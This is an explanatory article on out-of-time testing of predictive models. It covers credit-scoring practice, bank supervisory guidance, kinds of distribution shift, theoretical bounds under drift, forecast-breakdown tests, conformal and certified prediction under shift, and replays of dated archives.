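# Out-of-time testing as a measure of how reliable an AI system will be under changing conditions

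## What an out-of-time test is and what it is asked to show

An out-of-time test measures how well a predictive model performs on data from a later period than any of the data its developers used to build or choose it. The practice comes from credit scoring, where banks estimate which borrowers will fail to repay and use every model on people who apply after it is finished. Developers of trading strategies and many other machine-learning systems now run the same kind of test. They often take a good result as evidence that a system will stay reliable in use, even though conditions in use may differ from those in both the training and test periods.

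### The design of the test

A lender might want to estimate how likely a loan applicant is to default within twelve months. It builds a model on data from 2021 to 2023 and tests it on loans from 2024. The developers fit the model to one part of the older loans, the training data. Performance on those same loans, called in-sample performance, overstates how well any flexible model will do on new loans, because the model can pick up quirks of those particular borrowers. So the developers hold back another part of the older loans for validation, compare many candidate models on it, and keep the best. With hundreds of candidates, the best score is partly due to luck, so the validation score is also too high.

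Developers can also set aside some of the older loans and leave them untouched until the end. *Understanding Validation Samples Within Model Development* (2018), a guide from the credit bureau Experian, calls this an in-time or holdout sample, as opposed to an out-of-time one. In the example, only the loans from 2024 are out-of-time.

Late outcomes complicate the calendar. A loan from December 2023 can default at any point up to December 2024, so its outcome falls mostly in the test year. A model trained on it would learn from defaults that nobody could have known about on 1 January 2024. This error is look-ahead, the use in a test of information that did not exist at the moment of the simulated decision. To prevent it, the lender leaves a gap as long as the outcome takes to arrive. Twelve months is a natural length in banking: the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *IRB approach*,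 part of the international standards for bank capital, sets a one-year horizon for estimates of default probability. The lender's plan then looks like this:

| Date of loan | Outcome complete by | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | End of 2023 | Training and validation |
| 2023 | End of 2024 | Gap: left out |
| 2024 | End of 2025 | Out-of-time test |

The lender cannot finish this test before the end of 2025. If it starts using the model in January 2026, the newest training loan will be three years old and the test loans will be one to two years old. The gap keeps the test valid, but it also lengthens the period over which the result has to hold.

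A random split, which ignores dates when it divides loans into training and test data, would spare the lender much of the wait. It would also hide change over time, because both sets would cover the same months, with the same interest rates and lending policy. Marco Taboga formalizes the problem in StatLect's *Domain shift* (2021). Let L be the loss, meaning the size of the model's error on a case, z the background conditions, and U the limited set of conditions that held while the data came in. The average loss on a random test set is an unbiased estimate of E[L | z ∈ U], the expected loss under those conditions. The lender needs E[L], the expected loss under whatever conditions the model will meet, which can differ.

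An out-of-time test on 2024 data measures performance under the conditions of 2024 instead of those of 2021–2022, so the result applies to 2026 only to the extent that 2026 resembles 2024. Taboga says that holding out blocks of time gives a tentative idea of the damage from changing conditions, but not an unbiased estimate of future loss.

Taboga's worked example shows how much a test result can depend on the choice of window, the period that developers score as a unit. He fitted a model of inflation to 270 observations and scored it by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for. The average R² was 0.60 with five randomly shuffled test sets, but 0.38 with five contiguous blocks of time. Nearly all of the fall came from the earliest block, where R² was −0.67, worse than guessing the average; Taboga suspects a structural break near the start of the data.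 The other four blocks scored between 0.55 and 0.68. The average squared error rose much less, from 0.071 to 0.080, because R² penalizes errors more heavily in a period when the outcome barely moves. The latest block, the only one whose training data all came earlier, scored 0.68. A developer who had run only the standard out-of-time test, on the last fifth of the data, would have seen a better result than the random split gave and no sign of the poor performance in the earliest block.

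More familiar is the model that does well on a random split and then disappoints in use. *Implementing Out-of-Time Testing in Model Studio* (2023), a tutorial from the statistical software company SAS, includes an anecdote about a telecommunications firm's model for predicting which customers would leave. The model caught 72% of the leavers in its test data, but only 45% when the team checked five months after launch. The tutorial doesn't give a cause for the drop, which could have come from a fault in the launch rather than from changing conditions.

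A single later window gives the lender one score from one year, while a rolling series of windows, or walk-forward test, gives it several. *Train, validate and test partitions for out-of-time performance take planning and thought*, an undated tutorial that credits the suggestion to Roger Stein, describes fitting the model on everything up to a date, predicting the next period, then moving the date forward and repeating. Our lender could fit a model to loans from 2021 and test it on the first quarter of 2023, then add a quarter of training data and test on the second quarter, and so on to the end of 2024. That makes eight scores, each with a twelve-month gap between training and test data, and their spread gives some idea of how much performance varies.

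Eight scores provide less evidence than eight independent trials would, though, because neighbouring windows share most of their training data and much of the same economic conditions. Each score also comes from a freshly fitted model, so the series measures how well the lender's routine of regular refitting works rather than how one model performs over time without refitting.

A later window loses its value as a test once developers act on its results. SAS recommends that they pick the best model on test data, look for the best model again on the out-of-time sample, and switch to that model if the case for it is compelling. After that choice, the 2024 loans are validation data, and the lender has no out-of-time result left.

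The newest data is also what the lender would most like to train on. The *Train, validate and test partitions* tutorial favours refitting on all available data before launch, keeping the model's structure and re-estimating its coefficients. That is sensible for accuracy, but it leaves the launched model without an out-of-time score of its own. In January 2019 a bank raised a similar problem with the European Banking Authority, the EU agency that writes common rules for banks, asking whether it should use the latest year of data to estimate default rates or set it aside for the out-of-time test. The agency rejected the question in February 2022 without answering it, along with other outstanding questions from before 2020.

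### Kinds of change and measures of performance

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. For inputs x and outcome y, the joint distribution is P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), and either factor can change.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the distribution of inputs, while P(y | x), the relation between inputs and outcomes, stays the same. For example, the lender opens an online channel and gets twice as many applicants under 25, who default at the same rate as under-25s with the same finances did before. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x). This happens if living costs rise and borrowers with the same recorded income and debts as borrowers in 2022 now default more often. The lender can spot a change in its applicants on the day they apply, but it can detect a concept shift only from outcomes, which can take up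 to a year to arrive.

Performance also has more than one dimension. Discrimination is how well the model's scores rank defaulters above borrowers who repay. It is usually measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With an AUC of 0.78, the model puts 78 out of 100 such pairs in the right order. Calibration is how closely the model's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 20 should default.

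A model can still rank borrowers correctly by risk when its forecasts of how many will default are wrong. Suppose a recession doubles every borrower's risk. The ranking stays the same and AUC hardly changes, but 40 of those 1,000 borrowers default instead of the forecast 20, and a lender that set its interest rates by the forecast loses money. A claim that a model "held up in 2024" is therefore of little use unless it includes the measure used.

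Traders judge a strategy by its returns, commonly using the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of that excess return. A strategy that earns 8% a year with 10% volatility, while safe government bills pay 3%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

### Three claims that rest on one result

Suppose the lender's model reaches an AUC of 0.78 on the loans from 2024. People use a number like that to support quite different claims.

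The most modest claim an out-of-time test is asked to support is that the model worked once on later data. A clean test establishes this, within sampling error, which is useful because it catches models that merely memorised their training period. A clean test is easier to ensure with loan records, which have dates, than with a language model, whose training text may already describe the events of the test period.

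A bolder claim is that the model beats an alternative. Suppose the lender's old scorecard reached 0.74 on the same loans. Both models were tested on the same borrowers in the same economy, so an unusually easy year would tend to raise both scores, and the difference between them is often more trustworthy than either score alone. But that difference was measured in 2024, and if the new model's lead comes from a pattern peculiar to that year, it will disappear when the pattern ends.

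The claim that matters most to anyone about to rely on the model is that its performance will stay above a stated level, for a stated period, with a stated probability. Only this claim is certification. The lender might claim, for example, that AUC will be at least 0.75 in every quarter of 2026 and 2027, with 95% probability. Adding more test loans does little to support such a claim. A hundred thousand loans from 2024 could measure the model's performance in 2024 very precisely, but they are still a sample of one year. To certify the model, the lender has to either know how much performance varies from one period to the next or assume a limit on how much conditions can change, and any mathematical guarantee is only as good as that assumption. A single window scored as a whole gives no information about variation between periods, while a rolling series gives some, but only from the history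 the lender has on file.

### What bank supervisors ask for

By 2010 the test was textbook advice in credit scoring. Finlay (2010), in *Validation, Model Performance and Cut-off Strategy*, called it good practice to use an out-of-time sample whenever a model will be used some time after the date of its development sample. Glennon, Kiefer and colleagues, in *Development and Validation of Credit Scoring Models*, built scoring models for bank cards from a database held by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US regulator of national banks, and validated them on data from the same period and on later data.

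Supervisors have since written the test into their rules and guidance, nearly always alongside checks that continue after launch. When a bank uses statistical models to rate borrowers and calculate its own capital needs, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision requires it to document a validation process that includes out-of-time and out-of-sample tests. The bank must also monitor the model regularly and compare its outputs with actual outcomes.

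In the June 2026 version of its guide to internal models, the ECB (2026), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, says developers of default models should test them on random samples and on different time periods, unless that would leave too little data for training. The bank must then compare the model's performance at development with its performance in each later observation period. Banks should validate both ranking and calibration every year against numerical thresholds, and investigate any breach. For machine-learning models, the ECB wants validators to pay particular attention to out-of-time results, and perhaps to check more often than once a year.

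British guidance comes closest to addressing the problem of changing conditions. In *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), in force since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to set thresholds for acceptable performance and to record each model's "operating boundaries", the range of the data behind its estimates. Beyond those boundaries, in an economic shock for instance, banks should assume that the risk of model error is higher. On that view, a good score from a calm year is weak evidence that a model will perform well in a crisis.

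On 17 April 2026, three US federal agencies replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 letter, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), so accounts that rely on the letter are out of date. The new guidance lists out-of-time testing as one activity that model testing "may include", and describes comparison with real outcomes and ongoing monitoring as parts of validation. The agencies acknowledge that material model risk can remain even after rigorous validation. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for departing from it. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the regulator's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

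The April guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. The OCC said it plans to issue a public request for information on banks' use of AI. The OCC (2026) has also published a separate framework for examiners on banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence". It covers uses such as credit decisions and fraud detection, and has sections on performance monitoring and testing.

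## What theory says a later sample can guarantee

Suppose the lender's model reaches its AUC of 0.78 on the loans from 2024. Over the next two years, borrowers might behave much as they did in 2024, and the model would keep ranking them well. Or layoffs might fall mainly on the salaried workers whom the model rates as safest, and its AUC would drop to 0.60. When the lender decides whether to approve the model, it has the same loans, defaults and test result in both cases. Any rule that bases the decision on those records gives the same verdict in both, so a lender following it would either approve the model in the bad case or reject it in the good one.

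More data from before the split doesn't weaken this two-futures argument. The lender can get a guarantee only by adding an assumption about how much, or in what way, conditions can change. *Learning to Test* (2026) proves a formal version for detecting instability in dynamic systems. If a stable system and an unstable one produce the same observable data, a test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time in the stable system will detect the unstable one at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

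### Why new inputs do not settle the question

Once applications from 2026 arrive, the lender knows who is applying, but not yet who will default. In general, that is not enough to tell the two futures apart. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data without an assumption that determines how the new inputs relate to outcomes. This holds even with perfect knowledge of the old data, including outcomes, and of the new inputs.

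Their example contrasts covariate shift with label shift, a change in how common each outcome is while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. A version with loans shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose 10% of borrowers defaulted in 2024, and 60% of defaulters but 20% of repayers had missed a payment elsewhere. In 2026 the share of applicants with a missed payment rises from 24% to 32%.

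| | 2024 | 2026 under covariate shift | 2026 under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a missed payment | 24% | 32% | 32% |
| Default rate among them | 25% | 25% | 56% |
| Default rate among the others | 5% | 5% | 18% |
| Overall default rate | 10% | 12% | 30% |

The lender should expect about 12% of applicants to default if the mix of applicants has changed, but 30% if more people are heading for default and the missed payments are a symptom. It sees the same applicants in both cases.

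*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports the same problem in an experiment with a model that predicts which customers will leave. Importance weighting, a standard method that gives more weight to old cases of the kinds that have become more common, estimated the model's performance accurately when the customer population changed. But it did substantially worse than a baseline after a data fault altered customers' recorded activity but not their behaviour. A second method, which assumes that the records have shifted, beat the baseline under the data fault but did much worse than the baseline when behaviour itself changed.

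Some changes do not show up in the inputs. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes a case where the input distribution stays exactly the same but random errors appear in the outcomes.

People can still estimate performance under shift with some success. Garg and colleagues themselves proposed a simple method. On old labelled data, they find the confidence threshold at which the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new cases above that threshold is their estimate of accuracy on the new data. Across a range of image and text benchmarks, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones, though they note that it must fail under some kinds of shift. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) points out that anyone who relies on such a method implicitly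 assumes that whatever made it work in past experiments will hold for future shifts. That assumption may be reasonable for photographs from a new camera, but success on photographs is little evidence that the method will work for borrowers in a recession.

### Bounds that allow for drift

A common way to supply the missing assumption is to limit how fast conditions can change. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, measure change by its effect on models. For two periods with distributions D and D′, and a family H of possible models, they define the discrepancy as

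disc(D, D′) = the largest value of |L(h, D′) − L(h, D)| over all models h in H,

where L(h, D) is the expected loss of model h under D. Two periods can differ in many ways and still have a small discrepancy, so long as no model in the family does much better or worse in one than in the other.

Now take T independent cases, each from its own distribution D₁ to D_T, and a next period with distribution D_T+1. Mohri and Muñoz Medina prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the family satisfies

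next-period loss ≤ average loss on the T cases + 2R + average discrepancy + M√(ln(1/δ) / 2T).

R is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the family of models can fit pure noise, and M is the largest possible loss. The average discrepancy compares each of the T past distributions with the next one. For common families, R shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, and so does the last term. The average discrepancy doesn't shrink with more data, and can grow if the extra cases are older.

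An out-of-time test is a simpler case because the developers have already chosen the model, so the family has one member and R is zero. If the loss is the error rate, so that M = 1, and δ is 5%, the sampling term is 0.012 with 10,000 test loans and 0.0012 with a million. If the model's error rate will be 0.05 higher next year, the discrepancy term is 0.05 with either number of loans, and the extra 990,000 loans tighten the bound by about one percentage point.

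The one-model case also shows that the theorem alone is of little use to the lender. With a single model, the discrepancy is the change in that model's expected loss, which is what the lender wanted to know. To get a usable number, the lender has to assume a limit, Δ, on the change from one period to the next. If the error rate can change by at most 0.01 a quarter, then eight quarters after the test it can have risen by at most 0.08, and a model with a test error of 0.10 has a ceiling of 0.18 plus sampling error. Because the ceiling rises every quarter, the certificate needs an expiry date even under this assumption.

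The same trade-off applies to how much history to train on. If developers fit a model to only the last m cases, a larger m reduces the sampling error but adds drift of up to (m + 1)Δ. The best m balances the two and leaves an excess error on the order of (dΔ)^(1/3), where d measures the model family's flexibility. Earlier researchers had proved that this rate can't be improved in general. Because of the cube root, drift has to slow eightfold to halve this excess error.

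Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, consider it unrealistic to assume a known limit on drift, and their algorithm doesn't need one. It starts with the most recent case and keeps doubling the window of past cases until the longer window differs from the shorter one by more than sampling noise can explain. The result is nearly as good as if the drift had been known in advance. But the guarantee covers only the present distribution (time T), and extending it to next year again requires assuming a limit on change.

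Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, assumes a different kind of change: conditions switch between calm and crisis, and each state has its own fixed distribution. The gap between future and past error then has an exact formula:

future error − past error = (future crisis share − past crisis share) × (crisis error − calm error).

If a model errs on 8% of cases in calm periods and 30% in crises, its overall error rate rises by 4.4 percentage points when the share of crisis cases goes from 5% in the training data to 25% later. Poudel tested this kind of calculation on 25 years of global equity indices. A penalty computed from the crisis share that later occurred correlated with the actual performance gaps (rank correlation 0.729), but a penalty computed only from the training data did not correlate significantly. Poudel could recognise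 what crises looked like but could not predict when they would come, and describes the framework as a way to diagnose failures afterwards. Poudel also shows that if the training data contain no crisis, two different worlds can produce identical training data, and any learning method must do badly in at least one of them, whatever the sample size.

Bounds like these can also be far too pessimistic. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, observe that many models work well on data considerably different from their training data, even though discrepancy bounds rarely guarantee high accuracy there. They instead assume that some predictive relation links the two distributions, and work out when old data are enough and when developers also need new inputs or new outcomes. A model without a guarantee may therefore be sound, but the lender can't establish that from the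 test score.

### Testing for a forecast breakdown

Economists have a more modest tool, which checks whether a model's later performance is consistent with its earlier performance. *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2005) defines a forecast breakdown as out-of-sample performance that is significantly worse than in-sample performance.

Take a forecaster who fits a model of inflation to 200 months of data and then forecasts the next 100 months without refitting. For each of the later months, the forecaster computes the surprise loss:

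surprise loss = loss on this month's forecast − average loss over the fitting period.

If the average squared error was 4.0 over the fitting period and a later month's squared error is 7.0, the surprise loss for that month is 3.0. A single bad month means little, so the next step is to average the surprise losses over all 100 months. If the average squared error over those months was 4.6, the average surprise loss is 0.6.

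The null hypothesis is that the expected average surprise loss is zero. To test it, the forecaster computes

t = √n × average surprise loss / σ,

where n is the number of forecasts and σ is an estimate of the variability of the average, scaled up by √n. If t exceeds 1.645, the forecaster rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level. The test is one-sided, because better forecasts than expected don't normally count as a breakdown.

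The estimate of σ must include noise from both the fitting period and the later one. If monthly losses have a standard deviation of 3 and no correlation over time, setting σ to 3 gives t = 10 × 0.6 / 3 = 2.0, which looks like a breakdown. But this ignores the uncertainty in the fitting period's average of 4.0. Under Giacomini and Rossi's simplest assumptions, a single fit to 200 months followed by 100 forecasts multiplies the variance by 1 + 100/200, which lowers t to 1.63, just short of the threshold. Forecasters with short fitting periods should also correct for overfitting.

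A model can pass the test with poor forecasts if they were equally poor during fitting. Because the test uses an average, gains in some months can also hide losses in others. A model may fail because the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, or because the economy has become noisier, in which case it might still give the best available forecasts. Giacomini and Rossi's test can't distinguish these causes, so they don't treat every breakdown as a reason to replace the model. *Understanding Models' Forecasting Performance* (Rossi and Sekhposyan, 2010) later split performance into components for instability, predictive content and overfitting, and used them to study why economic models forecast exchange rates badly.

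Giacomini and Rossi also tried to predict breakdowns. They regressed past surprise losses on information available when the forecaster made each forecast, such as earlier surprise losses, market volatility or indicators of the business cycle. If the regression shows a stable pattern, the forecaster can use it to judge whether the next forecasts may be worse than usual.

They applied this to the Phillips curve, which forecasts US inflation from unemployment and past inflation. With the data available at the time, they found strong evidence of breakdown in forecasts one year ahead and little at shorter horizons. With later, revised data, they found some evidence at one month and none further ahead. The volatility of inflation and how much the Federal Reserve smoothed its interest-rate changes helped explain surprise losses at the one-year horizon. The fitted losses suggested breakdowns while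 Paul Volcker chaired the Federal Reserve, from 1979 to 1987, but not under his successor, Alan Greenspan.

This can give useful warning of a breakdown that resembles earlier ones. For example, a lender whose model has done badly each time unemployment rose could watch unemployment. But the regression assumes that the old warning signs still predict breakdowns, and a breakdown with a new cause may have no warning sign in the record.

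### What variation between windows can support

Most developers have a simpler record, with one score for each of several periods. Suppose a classifier was tested on six windows of 5,000 cases each. Its accuracies were 0.91, 0.90, 0.92, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.89, for an average of 0.90.

The usual calculation pools all 30,000 cases. The standard error is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 30,000) = 0.0017, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.003, or 0.897 to 0.903. Four of the six windows the developers have already seen (0.91, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.89) fall outside this interval. It describes average accuracy across those six periods and is not a forecast for a seventh.

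For a forecast, the developers should treat each window as one observation. The standard deviation of the six scores is 0.0141. With six observations, the 95% interval for one more is

0.90 ± 2.571 × 0.0141 × √(1 + 1/6) = 0.90 ± 0.039,

where 2.571 comes from the t-distribution with five degrees of freedom. The next window could plausibly score anywhere from 0.861 to 0.939, an interval more than eleven times as wide as the pooled one.

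The developers need more windows to narrow the interval, because testing more cases in each window would barely help. With 5,000 cases per window, chance alone would give scores a standard deviation of only 0.0042, so about nine-tenths of the variance between windows comes from real differences between periods. Even with unlimited cases per window, the interval would be about ±0.037.

The calculation assumes that scores are roughly normal and, more importantly, that the windows are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of the scores, including the future one, is equally likely. Exchangeability may not hold here, because the first three scores average 0.91 and the last three 0.89. A straight line through all six falls by 0.004 per window, but six points are too few to distinguish that slope from chance. If the decline is real, the interval is centred on the wrong value, and the error grows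 with each window. Decay curves from longer records can help to show whether it is real.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption, but with only a few past windows it gives a weak guarantee. If seven windows are exchangeable, the chance that the last one scores lower than all six before it is at most one in seven. So the developers can say, without assuming normality, that the next window has at least about an 86% chance of matching or beating the lowest past score, 0.88. To raise that to 95%, still using the lowest past score as the floor, they would need 19 past windows.

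The lender's certificate has to cover all eight quarters of 2026 and 2027 with 95% probability. If the scores are exchangeable and have no ties, the probability that none of the next eight falls below the worst of n past scores is n / (n + 8). With the eight quarterly scores from the lender's rolling test, that probability is 50%. Reaching 95% would take 152 past quarters, or 38 years of data. The lender would need fewer if it accepted a lower guaranteed minimum score and made stronger assumptions about the shape of the distribution, but the certificate would then depend on those assumptions.

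Neighbouring windows resemble each other, which reduces the evidence further. Poudel gives a formula for this loss when conditions switch between calm and crisis. If a calm day has a 1% chance of being followed by a crisis day, and a crisis day has a 4% chance of being followed by a calm day, then 6,300 trading days (about 25 years) amount to only 30 roughly independent blocks.

Rare events are harder still, because a record may not contain any. Suppose a trading model has ten yearly test windows and none includes a market crash. If crashes occur independently with probability p each year, the chance of ten years without one is (1 − p)^10. Setting this to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26. So at the 95% level, the ten years can't rule out a yearly crash probability of up to about 26%, though the true figure may well be 2%.

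Dividing the record more finely does not lower the yearly bound. Treating the decade as 120 months without a crash gives an upper bound of 2.5% a month, which compounds to the same 26% a year. Lowering the yearly bound to 5% would take 59 years without a crash, and lowering it to 1% would take 299. Few records are that long, and most contain too few distinct regimes to make up for their short length.

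### Conformal guarantees and their conditions

Conformal prediction applies the ranking argument to individual cases. The developer holds back some cases, measures the model's error on each and sorts the errors. With 99 held-back cases, the 95th smallest error becomes the margin around each new prediction. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 95% chance of falling within the margin. This guarantee holds for any model and any shape of data, but only if the new case comes from the same conditions as the old ones.

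*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) reviews several ways to relax that condition. Weighted versions correct for covariate shift when the developer knows how much more or less common each kind of input has become. Adaptive versions widen or narrow the margin as outcomes arrive, and keep long-run coverage under arbitrary shift. Other work bounds how far drift can reduce coverage. The adaptive version has a drawback for the lender, whose outcomes arrive a year late. It can also fall short of the target coverage for a period and still meet it in the long run by using wide margins later.

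### Certificates under imposed shift

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies selective prediction, in which a system answers only when it seems reliable enough and otherwise abstains or passes the case to a person. A certificate states that at least 90% of the system's answers are right, and the researchers deliberately changed the data to see what would happen. They measured precision, the share of answers that are right, and coverage, the share of cases the system answers.

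Even without shift, such a certificate can require a lot of data. If the permitted error rate is 10% and the true rate is 5%, an 80% chance of obtaining a certificate for one group of users requires 179 answered test cases. Certifying fifty groups at once requires 450 cases per group. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the limit, certifying fifty groups requires 13,407 cases per group.

Priye and colleagues then imposed shift on a system that sorts users' requests by intent. They began with label shift, raising the share of requests outside the system's scope to 30%, compared with 6.25% in the original data pool. Precision under the old settings fell to 0.753, below the certified 0.90. When they reweighted the test data using the true new proportions, precision recovered to 0.935, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated proportions, which are all an operator would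 normally have, it answered 68.7% and precision was 0.867, still below target.

Concept shift did more damage. The researchers left the inputs unchanged and turned some of the system's confident, correct answers into errors. Reweighting could not correct for this because the inputs had not changed. At 5% severity, fresh labelled data restored precision to 0.913 at a coverage of 0.517. At 10%, the procedure could no longer certify anything, and the system abstained on every request. A monitor that obtained correct labels for 5% of traffic detected a 2.5% concept shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time, so users would already have received many wrong answers under a certificate that looked valid.

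*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) reports a similar problem with certificates that an updated model is no worse than the one it replaces. Under drift, the difference between the two models changes, so there is no fixed value to certify. The paper's running interval can still cover an average over all the traffic so far, but it missed its moving target 6.4% of the time under smooth drift and 15.9% under sudden bursts. In a paired comparison, restarting the calculation on a sliding window reduced the misses to 0.01% and 6.5%, but it widened the interval because each restart discards data.

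Manoharan's experiments concern electricity grids, where operators must check that the network can survive the loss of any single line. Simulating every possible loss takes too long to repeat after each decision, so operators use a quick approximation to skip the cases that look safe. A certificate puts an upper limit on the share of skipped cases that would overload a line. In this study, the limit was 15%.

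Manoharan first used historical data to set a fixed threshold for skipping cases, much as a developer relies on a single out-of-time test. When heavier loads stressed the grids, the fixed threshold worked on one of three test networks. On the other two, the share of skipped cases that were unsafe reached 50% to 86%. Adjusting the threshold as outcomes came in helped, but not enough. On the largest network under stress, the quick approximation showed no overload for 97% of the cases that would cause one, so no threshold could screen them out.

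A fresh audit in every window, the period between one control decision and the next, did work. The system simulates a random sample of the possible line losses in full and sets the threshold from the results. If it can't certify a safe threshold, it simulates all of them. Under the guarantee, at most 10% of windows may exceed the 15% limit. In tests covering more than 6,500 windows, 5.8% of the windows on one network exceeded the limit, and none did on the other two networks.

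Manoharan also replaced the usual way of dispatching power with a cheaper one that did not account for the risk of losing a line. The share of line losses that would cause an overload rose from 30% to 61%. The threshold from historical data let through 16.6% unsafe cases, slightly over the limit. The audited method let through 4.3%, but it simulated 84% of the cases in full, compared with 54% for the historical threshold.

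The audit samples the same conditions it certifies, so it makes no forecast and holds up under any shift. It also depends on getting correct answers quickly. On the mid-sized network, a full simulation provides them in about 12 milliseconds. The lender would have to wait until the end of 2027 for complete outcomes on its 2026 loans, and the audit would then describe past conditions rather than current ones.

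### Tasks with no definable population

All these methods assume there is a population of future cases to sample from. That assumption is doubtful for a chatbot that anyone can ask about anything. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that anyone can write down a probability distribution over possible conversations, but this gives no reason to think future conversations will follow it. What people type depends on their own choices, the interface and the model's last reply. Without a justified link between the test questions and future use, they say, an average benchmark score can't serve as a guarantee.

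The objection is stronger against a general claim, such as "this assistant is 95% reliable", than against a claim about a bounded task, as Mukundan and colleagues accept. They suggest that regulators require explicit limits on the tasks, users, languages, tools and model versions that a claim covers, with evidence for each. If even a bounded task has no defensible distribution, they recommend testing specific scenarios and making narrower claims.

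The grid task is about as bounded as a task can be, because the operator can list every possible single loss, even in the largest test network, which has 1,751 lines. Drawing a random sample from that list requires no theory of where the cases came from. Language models can also have bounded tasks. Priye and colleagues certified a model's choice of which software function to call in response to a single request. The system could answer every request at a required precision of 70%, 79% of requests at 80%, and only 17% at 90%. They make no claim about longer tasks, in which each call changes the model's next input.

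Bounded tasks can still change once a model is in use. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts congestion on a network link. If operators reroute traffic based on its predictions, the predicted congestion may never occur, and the data behind the model's guarantee no longer describe the network. The lender has the same problem as soon as it rejects applicants based on the model's predictions, because it will never learn which of them would have repaid.

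## Replaying recorded data to see how performance decays

Any guarantee about a later period assumes a limit on how much conditions will change, and old records are the easiest way to find out how much performance has changed before. In a replay, researchers train a model on an early part of a dated archive, freeze the model, and score it on each later part in turn. They then move the end of the training data forward and repeat. With twenty years of records, they can track many models' performance over time without waiting for new outcomes.

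### Reading the table

The results form a table, with a row for each training period and a column for each test period. Suppose a lender with a long archive replays three of its yearly models. The AUCs below are invented, and for simplicity the example leaves out the wait for loan outcomes.

| Training data ends | Tested on 2019 | Tested on 2020 | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
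| 2019 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 2020 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 2021 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Each row shows one model's scores as it ages. The 2019 model scores 0.80 on held-out loans from 2019, the last year it trained on, and then 0.78, 0.72 and 0.75 in the next three years. An ordinary out-of-time test on the following year fills in only one cell of a row. The lender would have got 0.78, 0.73 or 0.77, depending on when it ran the test.

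Each column holds the test year fixed, which helps to separate the effect of a model's age from the difficulty of the year. Even the model trained on 2021 loans scores only 0.77 on that year. So of the 2019 model's drop from 0.80 to 0.72, about 0.03 comes from 2021 being harder to predict, and about 0.05 from the model not having been trained on loans from that year.

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) summarizes such a table with one number, called decay. It is the average of the scores on each model's final training period (0.80, 0.80 and 0.77 here) minus the average of all the scores on later periods. For the lender, that is 0.79 − 0.75 = 0.04. The number is useful for comparing models, but it combines gaps of one, two and three years and doesn't show the 0.72.

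### Which test best predicts later error

Researchers can also use an archive to check the testing methods. They hide the last part of each record, use each method to estimate a model's future error from the rest, and compare the estimates with the model's actual error on the hidden part.

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič's *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) did this with eleven methods, hiding the last 30% of each series. Some were forms of cross-validation, which cuts the data into parts (ten in this study) and tests on each part in turn after training on the others. The standard form shuffles the data first, much like a random split. The blocked form keeps each part as one unbroken stretch of time, though the model may still train on data from after the test block. Other methods trained only on data from before the test period. Holdout is a single out-of-time test on the last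 stretch of the available data. Repeated holdout picks ten random dates, then trains on the stretch before each date and tests on the stretch after it.

The researchers first simulated 1,000 series of 200 values from each of three stationary processes, whose average, variance and link between neighbouring values never change. Cross-validation generally estimated the true error more closely than a single holdout did, and a blocked version that leaves gaps around the test block ranked best on one of the three processes. This makes sense because, when nothing changes, testing on later data has no advantage, and using less data makes the estimate less accurate.

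On 62 real series, including water consumption, river flows, air quality and share prices, repeated holdout had the best average rank, and blocked cross-validation was the best of the cross-validation methods. Cerqueira and colleagues used a statistical test to split the series into 31 stationary and 31 non-stationary ones. On the stationary series, standard cross-validation ranked first and repeated holdout second. On the non-stationary series, the two holdout methods led and standard cross-validation was among the worst. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, while the methods that preserve time order tended to overestimate it. The evidence therefore favours out-of-time testing when conditions change, and several test periods over one.

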